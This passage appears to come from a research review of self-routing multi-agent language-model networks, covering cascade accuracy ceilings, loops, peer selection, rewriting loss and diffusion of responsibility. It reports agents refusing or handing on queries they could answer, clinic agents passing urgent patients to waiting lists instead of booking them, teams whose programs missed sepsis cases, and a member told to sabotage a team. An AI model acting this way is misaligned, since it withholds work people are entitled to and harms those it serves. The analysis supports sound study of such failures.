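| Planner | A planner writes three sub-questions, three agents answer them and another merges the answers | 6 | 75.2 | 73.1 |

When every position in the network used the largest model, the best structure beat the worst by about 10 points. With learned routers, the average gap was only 3.4 points, and no structure was best for every router. The chain came within about a point of the graph and needed four calls instead of seven. The scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test of 500 questions, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

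The graph's small lead may also have little to do with its links. Each of its agents attempts the whole question, so the system has three chances to find the answer, while the star and the tree divide the question into parts.

A single model answering alone did almost as well as the best of these teams. The highest score in the comparison was 81.0, by a graph that used one of the learned routers. In Feng and colleagues' main test, on a larger set of the same kinds of question, two other routers scored about 80.5 by picking one model to answer. For questions like these, choosing the right model seems to matter more than arranging several of them.

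### What has been tested with self-routing agents

No study discussed here compares a cascade, a tree and a mesh using the same self-routing agents. Zheng and colleagues proposed trees and meshes for DiSRouter but tested only a cascade. They expect other shapes to require sharing information about later models. DiSRouter's training would also have to change, because "I don't know" does not indicate which branch to try.

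Other experiments cover parts of the comparison. Bouchard varied the length of a cascade, the BiRouter paper limited how many other agents each agent could see, and Kim and colleagues replaced a central orchestrator with debate among peers.

A direct test would place the same trained agents in all three arrangements, give them the same queries and count the tokens used at every hop. It would need more than five agents, since the arrangements barely differ at that size. The agents would also need different specialities, since in a pool like DiSRouter's, where the models differ mainly in size, there would be little basis for dividing a tree into branches.

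## What goes wrong because each agent decides alone?

In a self-routing network, no agent sees everything that happens to a query before and after its own turn. This can lead to six kinds of failure, though most of them could also occur with a central controller.

| Failure | Would a central controller prevent it? |
|---|---|
| A confident wrong answer is final | No, unless it checks answers |
| Excessive caution sends queries to the last agent | No, but it can see the pattern and correct it |
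| Queries loop or reach dead ends | Yes, if it assigns each query only once |
| Agents don't learn which others are good | No, but it learns faster from pooled results |
| Content degrades as agents pass it on | No, if agents still rewrite one another's work |
| Nobody takes responsibility for the result | Only if it keeps the whole task in view |

### A confident wrong answer is final

When an agent answers a query, no later agent sees it, so nobody can correct a mistake. If the first agent answers wrongly on 10% of all queries, the network can't exceed 90% accuracy, even if every later agent is perfect. In a line of K agents, the ceiling is

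1 − (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_{K−1}),

where wᵢ is the share of all queries that agent i answers wrongly.

Suppose the first of three agents in a line answers 60% of queries and gets a tenth of those wrong, while the second answers 25% of all queries and gets a fifth of those wrong. Their wrong answers make up 6% and 5% of all queries, so the line's accuracy can't exceed 89%. If the last agent is right on 70% of the remaining queries, the line's accuracy is 84.5%. Replacing that agent with a perfect one would add only 4.5 points.

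Better calibration reduces the losses from the ceiling, but an agent sometimes has no sign that its answer is wrong, so another agent has to catch the error. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had neighbouring agents review each piece of work before the network used it. This was meant to address agents that keep responding normally while their work gets worse, for instance because of a corrupted memory or a broken tool.

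A neighbour with the relevant ability scores the work three times on a scale from 0 to 1. If the median is 0.40 or lower, two reviewers score the work separately, read each other's explanations and score it again. If their average is still 0.40 or lower, they write a correction. The two reviewers also step in when the standard deviation of the first three scores reaches 0.55, but this would almost never happen because the highest possible value for three scores on this scale is about 0.58.

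With some agents degraded, MeshHeal averaged 83.9% accuracy on three benchmarks, compared with 80.7% for Symphony, the best of the other systems. It used 51,000 tokens per task and Symphony used 115,000. Even 51,000 is far more than one model normally needs for such questions, so this kind of review would cancel the savings from a cascade.

The researchers simulated failures by changing the model behind an agent, so the reviewers were probably stronger than the agents they corrected. Review should help less when the reviewer has the same misconception as the agent it reviews. In a cascade, the next agent is usually stronger, so it is a suitable reviewer but costs more to run.

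### Excessive caution sends everything to the last agent

An agent that hands on too many queries does little harm to accuracy if the later agents are better, but it wastes money. If all five of DiSRouter's agents could answer a query, the first should answer it, at a cost of 0.1. If each of the first four agents refuses such queries half the time, the average cost is 0.25. If each refuses them 90% of the time, the average cost is 0.70, and about two thirds of these queries reach the most expensive agent.

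Needless refusals are harder to notice than wrong answers. A wrong answer may bring a complaint, but when an agent refuses, nothing shows whether it would have answered correctly. An operator could estimate how many refusals are needless by making each agent answer a small random sample of the queries it would otherwise refuse.

Agents that are too cautious can also overload the last agent by handing on too many queries. Agents that reason alike tend to choose the same option even when others are available. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), identical agents with the same record of past success all chose one option and left capacity elsewhere unused.

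Lai and Ye found that central routers can have the same fault. But a central router handles every query, so its operator can see the fault in one place.

### Loops and dead ends

In a mesh, unlike a cascade, agents may hand a query back and forth.

A *visited list* travels with the query and names every agent that has already received it. If agents never hand a query to anyone on the list, the query can make at most N − 1 hops in a network of N agents. But this rule can leave a query stuck. Suppose A is linked to B and C, and B's only neighbour is A. If A hands the query to B and B can't answer it, B has no agent left to hand it to, even if C could answer it.

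Letting B return the query to A solves this. The query then moves through the network branch by branch and can reach every connected agent within 2(N − 1) hops. With 1,000 agents, that could mean 1,998 hops, each of which might need a model call. The list also weakens privacy, because it shows every agent who else has seen the query.

A *hop limit* caps the number of times a query can be handed on but, as with flooding, can end the search too early. The most distant agents in DecArena's random networks of 1,000 are nine hops apart, so with a limit of eight, a query could not get from some agents to others even by the shortest route.

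When a query reaches the limit, the agent holding it must either give up or answer anyway. DEALS makes the agent work on the task. *POIROT* (2026), a system in which agents investigate which of them caused a failure, requires a verdict from any agent that has made eight model calls without giving one. Forcing an answer guarantees that the search ends, but it may produce a wrong answer where there would otherwise have been no answer.

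Cheng and colleagues report that in DecArena, remembering which agents had been visited raised both success and efficiency, while limiting communication raised efficiency but lowered success. But their main results give little support to the claim about memory. With Qwen3.8 27B, agents that could see their earlier contacts scored 5.0% on success and 36.1% on efficiency, compared with 5.2% and 37.5% for agents that couldn't. Each agent remembered only its own contacts, so a list passed along with the query might work better.

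Knowing the route doesn't always prevent loops either. *CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) gave each of 25 agents an encrypted message and the key to another agent's message. Each agent had to get its message to the agent holding its key and receive the decrypted text back, but agents could message only their neighbours. They could see the whole network and knew who held their key. The table gives results for a ring, where the shortest routes need 600 messages in total.

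| Model | Agents that succeeded | Messages sent | Sent the wrong way | Requests dropped | Repeated messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 2,049 | 17% | 3% | 82% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 142 | 2% | 19% | 21% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75% | 702 | 6% | 0% | 12% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97% | 729 | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3.5-4B repeated itself until it hit the test's limit of about 2,000 model calls. The gpt-oss-120b agents fell silent long before the messages could have arrived. Even GLM-5.2, the most reliable model on the ring, sent 1,248 messages on a chain where 624 would have been enough, and 45% of the messages it sent were repeats. Its agents stayed close to the minimum when they wrote in ordinary language instead of using fixed commands.

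Loops also occur in published software. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit. Fourteen of the loops were conversations between agents with no cap on turns. The confirmed loops were in 47 projects, fewer than 1% of those scanned, but the scan may have missed other loops.

Common software frameworks offer ways to limit loops, but developers sometimes omit them or put them in the wrong place. For example, a cap on the turns inside one agent doesn't stop a loop that runs through several agents. In a self-routing network, each query therefore has to carry a count of how many times it has been handed on.

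*LCM* (2026) describes a related problem in which an agent delegates its entire task to a sub-agent, which delegates it again, so no agent ever does any work. When a sub-agent delegates, LCM requires it to state which part of the task it is giving away and which part it will do itself. Each delegation must make the task smaller, so the chain has to end even without a depth limit. This rule doesn't suit handing on, where an agent passes along the whole query. For that chain to be sure to end, something else has to shrink at every hop, such as the number of agents that haven't seen the query.

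### Agents don't learn who is good

An agent can pick a poor neighbour and never find out that another is better. This often happened in Choi and colleagues' test with two peers, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The agent couldn't answer the questions itself, so its task was very close to handing a query on.

An agent can get stuck with the worse of two peers if it tries each one once and then always picks the one with the higher success rate so far. Suppose the better peer answers 60% of questions correctly and the worse one 50%. There is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that the better peer fails its first question and the worse one succeeds. The agent then never tries the better peer again, because that peer's recorded success rate stays at zero while the other's stays above zero. The agent's expected accuracy on every later query is 10 percentage points lower than if it had picked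 the better peer.

The language models did this even though their prompt included a warning that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. They also heavily favoured one peer when both were equally good. Even when one peer had a success rate of 10% and the other 50%, Qwen2.5-7B often sent nearly every question to the worse peer.

In a further test, one peer was right 60% of the time and the other 40%. The researchers counted how often Qwen2.5-7B chose the worse peer for most of the last ten questions.

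| Help given to the model | Runs that ended with the worse peer |
|---|---|
| Past results only | 50.0% |
| Past results and a formula with a bonus for uncertainty | 23.3% |
| Scores from a calculator that applied the formula | 0.0% |

So the model could act on the formula's scores but couldn't reliably calculate them. This is easy to fix, since ordinary software can do the arithmetic.

Choi and colleagues' full remedy, MACE, predicts how useful each peer will be and adds a bonus for uncertainty. The prediction draws on the peer's past results, the stage of the discussion, and how much the peer's last answer differed from the agent's own and from everyone else's. The agent then consults the peer with the highest total.

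In groups whose members held different documents or ran on different models, MACE chose peers better than prompting or random choice did. It kept this advantage after the researchers froze what it had learned. With prompting alone, GPT-5 consulted the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions on a set of science questions.

MACE needs feedback on how good the answers were and summaries of every agent's previous answer, which many self-routing networks can't provide. Its agents also consult peers to improve their own answers, whereas an agent that hands on a query gives it up.

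A central router must try different models too, but it needs fewer trials because it can pool the results. If 100 agents each need 20 trials to assess the same neighbour, they run 2,000 trials in total when they work separately, but only 20 if they share a record.

Records can also go out of date because, as in Q-routing, agents that stop using a peer get no evidence that it has recovered. To handle this, MeshHeal uses *probes*, occasional pieces of work that it gives to an isolated agent and two reviewers score. In tests by Chen and colleagues, degraded agents stayed out of ordinary work until they recovered, then returned to normal routing.

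### Content degrades on the way

Some networks pass along a rewritten query instead of the original. Fernandez (2026), in *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades*, tested this with three agents that rated political claims. A Collector wrote a neutral report on each claim, and an Evaluator turned the report into a critical assessment. A Decider, which saw only the assessment, chose one of six labels from "pants-fire" (a blatant lie) to "true".

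The test used 50 claims, ten from each category except "true". With GPT-4.1-mini, the Decider labelled 48% of them "half-true" and 42% "barely-true", and never chose "mostly-true" or "true". Since each category had only ten claims, at most 25 of the 50 labels could have been right. When a single agent read the claims directly, it spread its labels more widely.

To find where the loss occurred, Fernandez converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the average distance between categories. The distance was 0.148 for both the original claims and the Collector's reports, but fell 10.3% to 0.133 for the Evaluator's assessments. The same design reduced the distance by 28.2% for film reviews and 9.1% for emergency patients' complaints. Each of these tests used only 50 examples, so the smaller falls could be partly due to chance. An earlier version of the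 paper reported a fall of 41.7% for the political claims, but that test mixed Italian prompts with English texts.

When the Evaluator passed the report on unchanged, the distance stayed the same. When it looked for reasons to believe each claim, the distance rose well above the original level, but the Decider then mostly chose "mostly-true" or "true". Keeping the categories apart therefore does not ensure an accurate final decision.

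Handing on the original query avoids most of this problem. An agent that adds notes should attach them to the query, not replace it, although this gives every later agent more to read. The problem can also occur under central control, because a supervisor may reword messages, as in Fu-Hinthorn's test.

### Nobody takes responsibility

A group can produce a bad result even when each agent does its own part well. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, both had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

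The goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both was impossible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treatment cost $4,000 while discharge cost $500. Catching 27 cases, the minimum for the first goal, would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The researchers measured which goal the agents sacrificed, using the single agent's choice as the standard.

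With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and no more than about 5 with two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behaviour in one team is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

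To find the cause, the researchers had a model read the transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix the problem after noticing it. These three behaviours statistically explained 84% of the sepsis gap. That figure may be too high, because the model knew how each run had ended when it labelled the transcripts, although it had to support its labels with quotations. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

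The table shows how many more sepsis cases the programs caught than those of the ordinary team, averaged over the models.

| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 |
| Team with one programmer as safety lead | 26.4 |
| Team with both a document and a lead | 31.8 |

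Making one agent responsible for safety, with the ability to change any part of the program, usually worked. Peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety, or telling them to report concerns to the manager, did not reliably help either.

This setting differs from self-routing because a manager divided the task and the programmers handed nothing on. The team also had a central controller, which didn't prevent the problem. The settings are similar in that an agent that hands on a query has finished its own job and has no reason to check what happens next. A self-routing network could also appoint one agent to check final results, but the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

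*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams of agents that each serve a different user but share a resource with a coordinator, a single agent that serves all the users. The table gives the proportion of the best possible result achieved for two shared resources, and the proportion of urgent patients handled successfully for the clinic.

| Shared resource | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
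|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the computing task, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a lead to direct the others improved results at every team size.

Of these settings, the clinic is the most similar to handing on a query. Its calendar was full, so an agent could fit in an urgent patient only by moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents often passed the patient off instead, for example to a waiting list or the emergency department. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the agents did this with 53% of the patients they failed to book in time. The share was 78% when the facts arrived over several calls.

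Among the patients whose facts arrived over several calls and whom Opus 5's agents failed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases, so missing information was not always the cause. Letting agents message one another didn't reliably help, and Opus 5's agents did better without it.

Instructing the agents not to pass urgent patients off, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call largely solved the problem. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, above both coordinators. The coordinators didn't have these instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that a team is better than a coordinator.

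Different settings needed different remedies. When agents shared a food order or a booking, letting only a lead agent check out worked no better than rerunning the task unchanged. The main problem was that agents checked out before reading their messages. Among failed Opus 5 runs, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages produced the right result in 73% of reruns, compared with 46% when nothing was changed.

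These agents had different users and competing interests, whereas most self-routing agents work on the same query for the same user. Also, once a patient is passed to a waiting list, no agent handles the patient any more, while a query that is handed on goes to another agent. But the clinic shows that an agent may pass on work it could have done, even when no one further along will do it. DiSRouter requires its last agent to answer, but a mesh needs another rule for who must act.

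Discussion can also leave no single model responsible for the answer. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had four models discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. In two survival exercises, the models ranked items by importance, and one model had the experts' reasoning. Even when the researchers told the team which model was the expert, the team's errors were 59% and 82% larger than the expert's. The other models often proposed a compromise instead of accepting the expert's ranking, and larger teams did worse. These exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old.

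The researchers also tested stronger models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

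The paper's headline shortfall of 6.3% to 41.1% is measured between the scores of the team that wasn't told which model was the expert and the scores in the last column. Those last-column scores are much like the oracle in routing, so part of the shortfall may be luck that no real team could capture. That team was clearly worse than the best single model only on MATH-500. When the researchers named the expert for each question, the team beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks.

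Handing a query on differs from these discussions because one agent writes the answer without averaging in weaker opinions. The version of discussion closest to self-routing let agents opt out of a question. When the expert was named, this version did better than open discussion only on MMLU Pro.

Compromise also limits the damage a single bad agent can do, which handing queries on does not. In the survival exercises, a member told to sabotage the team did little damage because the others diluted its influence. In DecArena, a single agent that misrouted queries cut the number of successes by more than half.
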